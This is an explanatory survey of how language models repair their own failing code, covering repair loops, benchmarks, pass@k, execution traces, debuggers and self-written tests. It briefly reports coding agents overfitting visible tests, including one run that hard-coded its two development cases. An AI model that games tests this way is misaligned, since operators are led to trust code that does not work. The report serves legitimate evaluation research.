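# How well language models debug and repair their own code without human help

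## What a repair loop is and how its success is measured

In self-repair, a language model revises its own failing code using only automated feedback, which consists of test results, error messages and sometimes a record of the values that variables took while the program ran. This happens in a repair loop, in which software runs the code, returns any failure to the model, and runs the model's revision. Each pass through the loop is called a round.

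Coding agents, meaning models that can read files, edit them and run commands over many steps, increasingly run for long periods with nobody available to fix them. Over a long enough period something breaks, for example because a library drops a function or an earlier edit was wrong. How long the agent keeps working then depends partly on whether it can repair the fault itself. Models seem to repair simple faults fairly well. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of repairs after changes to programming interfaces, reports that the first repair by the model GPT-5.6-luna passed hidden checks in 37 of 45 tasks on CPython, the standard version of Python, when the model was given no text from the release notes. Random choice would have passed about ten. However, the material the model was given often revealed the fix, and real faults don't always come with such clues.

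### The four stages

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) divides the repair loop into four stages. Its notation shows exactly what input the model has at each stage.

1. Generation. The model receives a specification ψ, which consists of a task in words and a set of unit tests (small checks that call the code on a known input and compare the output with the right answer). It writes a program p. In symbols, `p ~ M_P(ψ)`, where `M_P` is the programming model and `~` means that the program is a random draw: the same task can produce a different program next time.
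2. Execution. The harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, budget and prompts, runs p against the tests. If p passes them all, written `p ⊨ ψ`, the loop stops. If not, the run yields an error message e.
3. Feedback. A model `M_F` receives the task, the program and the message, and writes an explanation f of why the program failed: `f ~ M_F(ψ; p; e)`.
4. Repair. The programming model receives all of this and writes a repaired program r: `r ~ M_P(ψ; p; e; f)`.

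If r also fails, it can replace p for another round. In self-repair proper, `M_P` and `M_F` are the same model, and a single call usually produces both the explanation and the new code. Olausson and colleagues describe the stages separately so that they can substitute a better explanation and see what changes. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), by Xinyun Chen and three co-authors, is an early description of much the same method.

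The message e comes from either a crash, where an error raised by the language or a library stops the program, or an assertion failure, where the program runs but produces output that fails a test.

### One round on a short function

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, print a small task that will serve as an example. The function receives a list of whole numbers and must return the sum of the odd numbers that sit in even positions, counting positions from zero. Suppose that a model writes this:

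```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0)
```

The code picks out the even positions but never checks whether the numbers there are odd. Three examples come with the task, and they work as tests:

```python
assert solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12
assert solution([3, 3, 3, 3, 3]) == 9
assert solution([30, 13, 24, 321]) == 0
```

The wrong function passes two of them. In the first list, positions 0 and 2 hold 5 and 7, which happen to be odd, so the sum of 12 is right by luck. The second list contains nothing but threes. Only the third exposes the fault, because the function adds 30 and 24. A test runner would return something like this:

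```
AssertionError: assert 54 == 0
  where 54 = solution([30, 13, 24, 321])
```

This is the message e. A useful explanation f would be that the function filters by position and forgets to filter by value. The repair r then changes one line:

```python
    return sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)
```

All three tests pass and the loop stops after one round.

### What "without human feedback" means

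"Without human help" means that no person reads the failures or advises the model about them between its first program and its last. People still write the task and, in most experiments, the tests.

In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), people gave the model short hints in plain English, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 30% to 65% over four turns of conversation. That gain reflects the combined work of a person and a model, whereas in an unattended repair loop the model has to work out what to fix without human hints.

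*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews each change, from a human on the loop, who leaves the checking to machines but audits the results and decides what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system validates and applies its own changes without review. A repair loop that hands its finished patch to a reviewer has a human on the loop, while one that installs the patch itself is closed. Both can have the same four stages, but in the closed loop nobody is left to catch a repair that passes its tests and is still wrong.

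### The benchmarks

Researchers compare repair loops on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with tests attached. The example above comes from HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues wrote by hand so that the answers would not already be in models' training data. Austin and colleagues built another benchmark, MBPP. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced a third, APPS, with problems collected from sites where programmers practise and compete.

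| Benchmark | What it contains |
|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 Python functions to write from a short description, with 7.7 tests each on average |
| MBPP | 974 short Python problems at entry level, with three tests each, which the prompt shows to the model |
| APPS | 10,000 problems at introductory, interview and competition level, with an average of 21.2 tests per problem in the half reserved for testing |
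| BigCodeBench | Python tasks whose solutions have to call functions from many different libraries |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest problems with their publication dates, so that an evaluator can keep to those newer than a model's training data |
| SWE-bench | Real issues from GitHub projects, which the model must resolve with a patch that passes the project's tests |
| Terminal-Bench | Hard, realistic jobs that an agent carries out on a command line |

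Each task in the benchmarks listed before SWE-bench in the table is one self-contained program, while from SWE-bench onward an agent works inside someone else's code or on a whole machine. HumanEval has also become too easy to be of much use for strong models. Olausson and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 scored close to the maximum on it, which leaves very few failures for a repair loop to fix.

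### Visible and hidden tests

Without the third test, the wrong function in the example would pass all the others, and the loop would end immediately with a perfect score even though the program is wrong. More rounds would not help, because there would be no error message to return to the model.

For this reason, careful experiments use two sets of tests. The model can see the results of the visible tests, and often their text, while it works. It cannot see the hidden tests, which the experimenter runs on the final code. Not every study separates the two. Olausson and colleagues treat the full set of tests as part of the specification, so "success" in their results means passing the same tests that guided the repair. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it gives only an upper bound on how many programs are correct.

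The bound is loose partly for a reason unrelated to repair, which is that weak tests let wrong programs through on the first attempt. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded HumanEval's tests eightyfold, to an average of 764 per problem, and re-ran 26 models. Scores fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the score allowed. For one problem, ChatGPT had to return the sorted common elements of two lists. Its code sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which does not keep order. The code still passed the original tests. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the APPS solutions that had passed on very few tests. Of 12 that had passed two tests, 8 were wrong; of 6 that had passed three, 1 was wrong. Some of these problems have only "yes" or "no" as possible answers, so a program can pass two tests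 by guessing.

Among programs that pass every visible test, repair raises the share that fail hidden ones, because the model edits its code in response to the visible failures and stops as soon as they are gone. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving the same 465 first programs to different repair procedures, with at most two revisions each. Models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families had written the programs for 31 tasks. Without repair, 213 programs passed every visible test, and 12 of those (5.6%) failed hidden ones. When the harness returned the raw failure logs, 360 programs passed every visible test, and 49 of those (13.6%) failed hidden ones. With a more structured message, the failure rate was 13.9%.

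The pooled percentages understate how often repaired programs fail hidden tests. The loop never touches a program that already passes the visible tests, so the 360 programs include the same 213, with the same 12 failures. The other 147 reached a clean visible score only through repair, and 37 of them failed hidden tests. That is about one in four, compared with about one in eighteen for programs that passed straight away. Some of the difference must come from the tasks, since programs that need repair tend to belong to harder ones, and Liang and colleagues offer the pooled counts as a diagnosis, without a significance test. The counts are a reason to distrust the visible score, but repair still helped. With raw logs, 83 programs went from failing the hidden tests to passing them, and only 3 went the other way.

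Stronger models still do worse on hidden tests than on the tests they can see while debugging. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents on 119 repair and extension tasks from scientific software. The agents could debug against visible tests, while the hidden tests were loaded into a separate container only after an agent had submitted its patch. Claude Opus 5 averaged 96.64% on the visible tests and 75.11% on the hidden ones. It passed every hidden test on 47.90% of the tasks, the best result of the eight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100% on the visible tests but passed every hidden test on only 42.02% of the tasks. The hidden tests are deliberately severe, with changed scales, boundary values and checks for hard-coded answers, so the gap may well be smaller on ordinary software.

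In the extreme, runs fit the visible cases and little else. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build other agents, eleven runs scored at least 90 at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on held-out cases. One of them had hard-coded its two development cases, a practice known as special-casing.

It is sensible to show the model plenty of tests and judge its code on different ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that leaving the tests from earlier requests visible in a repository raised pass rates by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Those tests guarded against breaking old behaviour and revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on.

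### pass@k

A model's output is partly random, so a single attempt is weak evidence of what it can do. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k programs per task and see whether any passes, but the result jumps about from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and compute

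pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each task, then average over tasks. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance of picking nothing but failures.

If n = 10 programs, c = 3 of them pass, and k = 2, then 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failing programs, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. The simpler calculation 1 − 0.7², which treats the pass rate of 0.3 as exact, gives 0.51. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler method is biased.

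This measure can overstate how well a model will do unattended. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval tasks with one sample per task and 70.2% with a hundred, but the second figure assumes that something can pick a working program out of the hundred. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of tasks when HumanEval's tests picked the program, but only 44.5% when the program picked was the one to which the model had given the highest average log-probability. In a repair loop, the visible tests pick the program, with all the weaknesses described above. An operator may also want every run to work, not just one of several. In the example with ten programs, the chance that both members of a random pair pass is 3/45, or about 0.07.

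According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), evaluators commonly misapply the pass@k formula by setting n to the number of unit tests and c to the number of passed tests, all from a single program. Two agents that both succeed on 40% of tasks can then score 0.976 and 1.000 only because their test suites differ in size. Four passes out of ten tests, for example, give 0.976 at k = 5. Tests of one program are not independent attempts at the task, and a program that passes most but not all of its tests is still a failed repair. In the paper's small trial on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, an agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully resolved only one task.

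Pass@k assumes independent samples, but a repaired program depends on the failed one before it. Olausson and colleagues therefore treat the whole loop as one unit and count every program in it. For example, they compare ten first programs with one repair each against pass@20 for programs written from the task alone, so that both sides get the same number of programs. This count leaves out the explanations in the repair loop, which the model also has to generate. The overall trends stayed the same when they repeated the comparison using the total amount of text generated.

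## What tests, error messages and execution traces tell the model

A repair loop can only use what the harness returns to the model after a failure. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 200 tasks on real web applications, suggests how much this information matters. When 15 agents had to find the bugs themselves, the best passed 59.0% of the tasks and nine passed fewer than half. When five agents received a detailed description of the bug, all of them passed about 96%. A failing test falls somewhere between these conditions, because it shows that something is wrong but usually contains much less information than a good bug report.

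### Crashes and assertion failures

Suppose that the model had written the earlier function, which sums the odd numbers in even positions, as a loop:

```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(0, len(lst) + 1, 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += lst[i]
    return total
```

The range runs one position too far. On a list of four numbers, the program tries to read a fifth and crashes:

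```
  File "solution.py", line 4, in solution
    if lst[i] % 2 == 1:
IndexError: list index out of range
```

The fault is on line 3. This traceback (the list of calls and lines that led to the error) points to line 4 and shows what went wrong there. The assertion failure in the earlier example, `assert 54 == 0`, came with the input and both outputs but did not point to any line of the function.

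*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) explains why this difference is general. A program crashes when it breaks a rule of the language, which the interpreter can detect without any information about what the programmer wanted. Code that adds up the wrong numbers breaks no such rule, so the error shows up only when a test compares the result with the expected value.

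An assertion failure also appears further from its cause than a crash does. For a fault to show up, the faulty line has to run and corrupt a value, and that value has to reach the output. A crash usually stops the program soon after the corruption. An assertion failure appears only at the end, and its traceback gives the line of the assertion in the test, wherever the fault lies.

Repair loops seem to fix crashes more often than wrong answers, which show up as assertion failures. Adnan and Kuhn ran four Qwen2.5 models through a loop with up to five repairs per task. Of the failures that remained, 79% were assertion failures on BigCodeBench, 93% on LiveCodeBench and all 40 on HumanEval. In their earlier runs on BigCodeBench with related models, assertion failures made up 47% to 55% of all errors that occurred during the runs. The comparison is rough because the models were not identical. In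 the earlier runs, the share was higher for larger models, which made fewer mistakes that caused crashes.

### How much information each kind of feedback can hold

Adnan and Kuhn put the argument in terms of information theory. They treat the fault as a single unknown line L among n lines. If every line is equally likely, the uncertainty about L is log₂ n bits. For 32 lines that is 5 bits, because five yes-or-no answers that each halve the candidates are enough to single out one line. The information in a piece of feedback o is the amount by which it reduces the uncertainty:

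I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o)

Here H(L) is the uncertainty before the feedback and H(L | o) is the average uncertainty that remains after it.

For a given program and failing test, a loop could return the full execution trace τ, the returned value y, or only the verdict b (pass or fail). The trace ends in the returned value, and comparing that value with the expected one gives the verdict. Both y and b therefore follow from τ. Processing data can discard information about its source but never add any, so

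I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

A test's pass-or-fail verdict contains at most one bit of information. The value the code returned can contain more, and an execution trace can contain more still, because many different runs can end in the same wrong value.

In practice a verdict often carries far less than one bit. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible edits, exactly one of which is right, and no reason to prefer any of them. Finding the right one takes about 10 bits. If the model tries one edit and it fails, 999 remain, and the uncertainty has fallen by log₂(1000/999), or about 0.0014 bits. Removing a single bit would take 500 failed guesses. Verdicts become useful when the model already has a good idea of the answer. If the edit it considers most likely has an even chance of being right, testing it yields a full bit. A loop that returns only verdicts therefore depends almost entirely on how well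 the model guesses.

The inequality concerns the information in the feedback, and a model may be unable to extract all of it. Adnan and Kuhn acknowledge this and note that a longer trace can even reduce how much the model extracts, by distracting it from the relevant part.

They still expect traces to help because a model without one has to simulate the program itself. If it gets each step right with probability 0.98, it gets 50 steps in a row right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With a trace, it can look the values up instead. The 98% is an assumption, however, and models have become much better at predicting what code does. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CRUXEval, a benchmark that asks for the output of short Python functions. Earlier models predicted 46% to 81% of outputs correctly, and recent reasoning models predict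 93% to 98%.

### Traces against fresh attempts

Adnan and Kuhn tested the argument with a method they call Breakpoint Debugging. When a program fails an assertion on a visible input, the harness runs it again under a tracer and writes the values into the code as comments. For the faulty function from the earlier example, written as a loop, the result would look roughly like this:

```python
def solution(lst):               # lst = [30, 13, 24, 321]
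    total = 0                    # total = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(lst):  # x = 30, 13, 24, 321
        if i % 2 == 0:           # true for x = 30, 24
            total += x           # total = 30, 54
    return total                 # returned 54, expected 0
```

The harness shortens long sequences and caps the trace at 6,000 characters. When a program crashes, the harness returns an ordinary error message, since the traceback already points near the fault.

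Adnan and Kuhn tested the Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the tasks on which the ordinary loop had used all five repairs and ended in an assertion failure. They then allowed up to six more calls per task. One group of runs started again with a new program and repaired it up to five times with traces, while the other made six fresh attempts without feedback. (The abstract refers to five further generations, but the protocol allows six in both groups.) The table counts a task once for each model that had failed it.

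| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Six fresh attempts | Repair with one trace | Repair with all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) | 261 (25.8%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) | 18 (45.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (4.5%) |

The paper gives the repair rate with one trace on BigCodeBench as 26.7% in its abstract and conclusion, but 29.5% in its results table. The table's figure is the one to use. The table counts 299 repairs across the four models (93, 85, 63 and 58), and adding these to the tasks that the ordinary loop had solved gives the 78.4% accuracy that the paper reports for the whole benchmark. A repair rate of 26.7% would give about 77.8%. The 26.7% figure also matches no row of the table, and the paper doesn't explain it.

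On BigCodeBench, repair with traces beat fresh attempts by about seven percentage points and was ahead for all four models. The gap was wider for the larger models. With the 7B model, repair with one trace solved 29.1% of the unsolved tasks and fresh attempts solved 26.2%. With the 72B model, the figures were 27.1% and 15.9%. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again when it gets no new information. On HumanEval the two methods performed equally well. On LiveCodeBench fresh attempts were ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

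It is less clear that the trace itself caused the gain on BigCodeBench. The runs with traces started by writing a new program and then repaired it, but no runs repaired a new program using ordinary error messages. The ordinary loop scores zero on these tasks only because Adnan and Kuhn selected tasks it had failed, and a second run would have solved some of them. Before the model saw any trace, its new programs solved 9.5% of the tasks, about a third of what the runs with traces solved in total. Each configuration also ran only once.

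Traces did seem to change how the models repaired code. With one trace, the share of repairs that returned exactly the same code fell from 28% in the ordinary loop to 8% on BigCodeBench, and from 23% to 6% on HumanEval. The edits also became larger, and the share of attempts after which more tests passed rose from 13% to 17% on BigCodeBench and from 12% to 24% on HumanEval. Some of this may again come from the selection, since a loop that had failed five times in a row was probably stuck.

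On each benchmark, the models together repaired fewer tasks when shown a trace for every failing test than when shown only the first trace. But the 32B model repaired more tasks on BigCodeBench with all traces (66) than with one (63). The models also referred to the traces less often when given several, which fits the idea that long traces are hard to use.

Token use supports the same conclusion. If a trace makes each call ρ times as long, it reduces total tokens only if it cuts the number of calls by more than 1 − 1/ρ. Including one trace made each call 15% to 21% longer, so it had to cut calls by 13% to 17% to offset the extra length. It cut them by 16% on BigCodeBench and 30% on HumanEval, and total tokens fell by 3.9% and 16.0%. On LiveCodeBench it cut calls by only 3%, and total tokens rose by 16.7%. Including all traces raised the total on every benchmark, by 19% to 49%.

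### Hidden tests and misread tasks

When a hidden LiveCodeBench test failed, the harness reported only that a hidden test had failed. It could not show a trace without revealing the hidden input. On 27.8% of the unsolved LiveCodeBench tasks, the ordinary loop had produced a program that passed every public test and failed only hidden ones. In these cases the model received at most one bit of information per round, and its changes risked breaking a program that already passed every public test.

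But hidden tests explain only part of the result. Adnan and Kuhn also scored the same runs on the public tests alone, where the model saw the input, both outputs and the trace. Runs with one trace passed the public tests on 28.5% of tasks, compared with 27.8% for the ordinary loop, and about half of that difference came from the new first program. So seeing the failing input was not enough to make traces useful.

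Their explanation is that models usually fail competition problems because they choose the wrong algorithm or misread a constraint. The annotated function above shows why a trace doesn't help much with such errors. The trace shows that the program added 30 and 24. A model that had interpreted the task correctly but left out the check for odd numbers would spot the mistake, because both numbers are even. A model that had misread the task as adding up everything in even positions would find nothing wrong in any line. The test would show that the answer should be 0, but the trace would show the code working as intended.

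*Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) ranks hints in six levels: the symptom, the kind of input that triggers it, the information the program fails to track, the location of the fault, the missing condition or reasoning, and the direction for a new implementation. A trace supplies evidence for the first four levels, but the missing condition has to come from the task description, which the model has already misunderstood once.

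Adnan and Kuhn didn't label the causes of the failures, so this explanation is plausible but untested. They still recommend tracing only assertion failures and showing the model one trace. When the failing test is hidden or the task is algorithmic, they recommend using the budget for fresh attempts.

### Letting the model operate a debugger

A fixed trace contains only what the harness was set up to record. Human programmers more often use a debugger, which pauses a running program at a chosen line (a breakpoint) and lets them inspect the variables there. Research on repair loops has likewise moved from giving the model recorded values to letting it control a debugger.

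LDB (Li Zhong, Zilong Wang and Jingbo Shang, 2024) is an early example of debugging from a recorded execution trace. It splits a program into basic blocks (stretches of code without branches), records the variables at each boundary, and prompts the model to check each block in turn. *InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the model control the debugger. One agent sets breakpoints, inspects values and tries out changes inside the paused program without editing the file. It then passes a diagnosis to a second agent, which writes the patch.

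Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches with several simpler ones on programs that Qwen2.5-Max had got wrong, allowing five patches per bug. They left out bugs that only private tests could trigger, so the model always had a failing input to examine.

| Method | What the model works from | BigCodeBench bugs fixed (of 607) | LiveCodeBench bugs fixed (of 151) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct repair | The error message | 8.73% | 3.31% |
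| Rubber-duck debugging | Its own line-by-line explanation of the code | 57.00% | 5.30% |
| Simulated trace | Its own prediction of what the code does | 58.32% | 6.62% |
| LDB | Recorded values at each block | 64.58% | 7.95% |
| InspectCoder | A debugger that it controls | 67.87% | 12.58% |

On BigCodeBench, most of the improvement came from making the model explain the code before changing it, which requires no runtime values. Giving it real values instead of simulated ones added about six points, and letting it control the debugger added three more. The paper's headline gain of about 60% over LDB on LiveCodeBench represents 19 bugs fixed, compared with LDB's 12. Most of the bugs there remained unfixed under every method, even though each had a visible failing input. This is consistent with Adnan and Kuhn's results on the same benchmark.

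The debugger helped only when extra software checked the model's commands. Each debugger command depends on the state left by earlier ones, so a command at the wrong moment can disrupt the whole session. Wang and colleagues wrote a layer that tracks this state and blocks invalid commands. Without it, the share of BigCodeBench bugs fixed fell from 67.87% to 25.70%, far below what the model achieved by just explaining the code.

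*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) provides an environment in which agents can use pdb, the standard Python debugger, on whole repositories. In one example, a short script downloads a table of Titanic passengers and crashes when it tries to compute the median of a column called "Price", which doesn't exist. The traceback gives the exact line, but neither it nor the code shows the right column name, which is in the downloaded data. The agent pauses the program at that line, prints the column names, finds one called "prix", and makes the repair.

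In this environment, access to pdb lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and raised those of reasoning models such as o3-mini, according to Daxerer and colleagues. The best results, which Willison (2025) gives in a note on his blog, came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 issues. It resolved 37.2% without the debugger, 48.4% with it, and 52.1% when the debugger became available only after five rewrites. Microsoft's *Debug-gym*, a shorter account of the same work, attributes the remaining failures to a lack of debugging sessions in the models' training data. The gain from pdb may overstate its value, because the agent without it had no shell. That agent could view files, rewrite them and run the tests, but to see a variable it had to add a print statement, which used up one of its ten rewrites.

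Later work has tried to make the debugger easier to use. Garg and Huang (2026), in *Debug2Fix*, give it to a subagent and report improvements of more than 20% for certain models. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) reports that stepping through code line by line uses up an agent's budget and leads to unproductive loops. Its interface instead shows a whole function call at a time, and a basic agent using it resolved 63.8% of its SWE-bench tasks. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict a debugger's output without running the program.

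### Whether an agent with a shell needs a debugger

Most of these studies add a debugger to an agent and change other things at the same time. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, isolated the debugger's effect by comparing an agent that had only a shell with one that had only pdb and a restricted way to run Python scripts for setup. Everything else was the same, and both agents could read and run the failing tests. Two models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified three times with each set of tools.

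Both models resolved more tasks with the shell than with the debugger. With the shell, they both resolved 56.7% on average. With the debugger, Nemotron resolved 49.6% and GPT-OSS 40.3%. When an agent had both tools, the rates were 58.1% and 57.9%, close to those with the shell alone. A shell lets an agent insert print statements and run its own scripts, so the agent can recover most of what a debugger would show.

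The two tools might still be good at different bugs, in which case an operator could gain by running one agent of each kind. Magnuson and colleagues tested this with a version of pass@k that mixes agents. If two agents each make three runs at a task and succeed c₁ and c₂ times, the estimated chance that at least one succeeds when each runs once is

1 − (3 − c₁)(3 − c₂) / 9

Averaged over the tasks, one shell run plus one debugger run solved 60.3% with Nemotron and 60.0% with GPT-OSS, while two shell runs solved 62.7% and 64.7%. In a single pair of runs, the debugger agent appeared to solve problems that the shell agent couldn't, but across all the runs, the shell agent solved many of them too.

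This affects how far the earlier results can be trusted. Wang and colleagues report that InspectCoder fixed 33 bugs that four competing methods did not, but they ran each method only once, so nobody knows how many of those fixes would recur in a second run. In a pilot by Magnuson and colleagues, also based on a single run, Nemotron's debugger agent scored slightly higher than its shell agent, at 57.0% against 55.6%. The pilot also tested a debugging subagent, similar to Garg and Huang's, which did worse than the plain shell for both models. This is weak evidence against Garg and Huang's result because it comes from a single run on a different benchmark.

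Magnuson and colleagues also saw debugger agents fail to use the runtime information available to them. These agents edited files without ever looking at the program's state, then alternated between failing tests and more blind edits until the budget ran out. The researchers responded by locking the editing tool until at least one debugger command had succeeded.

For short programs, current models hardly need tests, error messages or execution traces to locate a fault. Daxerer and colleagues planted 610 one-line faults in 144 solutions to LeetCode problems and asked three models to name the faulty line. From the problem description and the code alone, the models found between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults. The researchers then rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables, adding dead code or restructuring loops. The lowest score was still 96.7%,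 from Luna 6. Many of the new mistakes involved conditions that had been rewritten as double negations. The models mistook the odd-looking line for the fault, though running the program would have shown that the line worked.

Luna 6's token use also depended on how the tools were offered. On the rewritten programs, the model averaged 2,000 tokens per fault without tools. When prompted to gather runtime evidence, it used the debugger every time, and its accuracy rose to 98.8%, but its average rose to 55,000 tokens. When the tools were optional, it almost never opened the debugger and reached 98.2% with 3,300 tokens. Sol 6.1, the strongest of the three models, scored 99.9% in all three conditions.

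These programs were ideal for reading because their original versions were short, with a median length of between 8 and 19 lines depending on difficulty, each came with a precise description, and the prompt stated that there was exactly one bug. Daxerer and colleagues caution that the findings don't carry over directly to repositories with many files, where the relevant code may not fit in the model's context. Magnuson and colleagues tested repositories, but only 22 of their 500 tasks needed changes to three or more files, which is too few to show whether a debugger helps with the hardest bugs.

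## Repairing against tests the model wrote itself

In the experiments described so far, the tests came with the task. Much everyday code has no tests, so a model working unattended has to write its own. The interpreter still shows what the code does, but the model that wrote the program now also supplies the expected values, and some of them will be wrong.

### How a wrong test breaks correct code

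Take the earlier task again, in which a function returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, counting from zero. Suppose that the model gets it right the first time:

```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)
```

It then writes two tests, but works out the expected value in the second by counting positions from one:

```python
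assert solution([3, 3, 3, 3]) == 6
assert solution([4, 3, 6, 5]) == 8
```

The right answer to the second test is 0, because positions 0 and 2 hold 4 and 6, which are both even. The test fails with `assert 0 == 8`, and the message doesn't show whether the code or the test is wrong. A model that treats the test as correct will change the first condition to `i % 2 == 1`, so that the function adds 3 and 5 to get 8. Both tests then pass and the loop stops. But the function now returns 1 for `[5, 8, 7, 1]`, where it used to return the correct answer, 12.

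Wrong code can also pass self-written tests. If the model had counted from one in the function too, the code would have passed and the loop would have ended without a repair. The risk is greater when the model has misread the task, because it writes both the code and the tests from the same description.

### Self-correction without outside information

The worry that models can't check their own work goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked models to review their answers and try again, without telling them whether the answers were right. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the revisions as soon as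 an answer was right, the same two scores rose to 97.5% and 89.7%. They concluded that the models often changed right answers to wrong ones because they could not tell the two apart.

Those models are now old. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen, Wang and Qu write that almost every new system bases its critique on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code. They also cite later work in which unaided review still helps somewhat when the model checks explicit constraints.

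Newer models do repair code more reliably when the tests are sound. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four repair attempts per problem. All of them improved, including a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. However, the benchmarks' own tests both guided the repairs and judged the results, so these gains don't show that the models can repair code without outside information.

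Self-written tests fall somewhere between these two situations. Running the program gives information from outside the model, but the model wrote the expected value that the output is compared with, and that value may be wrong.

### The experiment by Chen, Tao and colleagues

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) evaluated repair loops that rely on tests the models wrote themselves. Four models each wrote a program and ten tests from the problem description, then had up to two rounds of repair. The researchers scored the final programs on the benchmarks' tests, which the models had not seen during repair.

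The study compared two ways of judging a program. The first uses the final output. The harness compares it with the expected value in the self-written test, then gives the model either only the verdict or the full details of a failure. The second uses intermediate states. The harness gives the model an execution trace for the test's input, recorded block by block as in LDB, without the expected value or the verdict. The model has to decide from the trace whether the program did what the task asks.

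The table gives the percentage of problems solved before repair and after two rounds. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are Liu and colleagues' expanded versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

| Benchmark | Model | Before repair | Verdict only | Verdict and details | Trace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| HumanEval+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
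| HumanEval+ | Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |
| MBPP+ | GPT-4o | 76.5 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 79.1 |
| MBPP+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.0 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| MBPP+ | Llama 3 70B | 71.2 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 69.6 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.6 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 46.0 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
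| LiveCodeBench | Llama 3 70B | 30.2 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 35.8 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 36.4 |

Repair that judged programs by their final output mostly made them worse. Only GPT-4o gained from it, mainly on LiveCodeBench. Errors in the tests explain much of this. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected values on HumanEval were right, but only 59% of its ten-test suites were free of errors. If the errors had fallen at random, about 34% of the suites would have been error-free (0.898¹⁰), so the errors must have clustered on certain problems, as one would expect if the model had misread those problems or found them hard to work out by hand.

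These figures also show why easy problems suffer. GPT-4o solved 144 of HumanEval's 164 problems at the first attempt, and 67 of its suites contained at least one wrong value. Even if all 20 wrong programs had come with faulty suites, at least 47 correct programs would have faced a test that they could only fail by being correct. A failed test was therefore more likely to be a false alarm than a real fault. On LiveCodeBench, where GPT-4o's first program was wrong more than half the time, a failure was better evidence of a bug. (One sentence in the paper reports the opposite for LiveCodeBench, but the explanation that follows it only makes sense this way round.)

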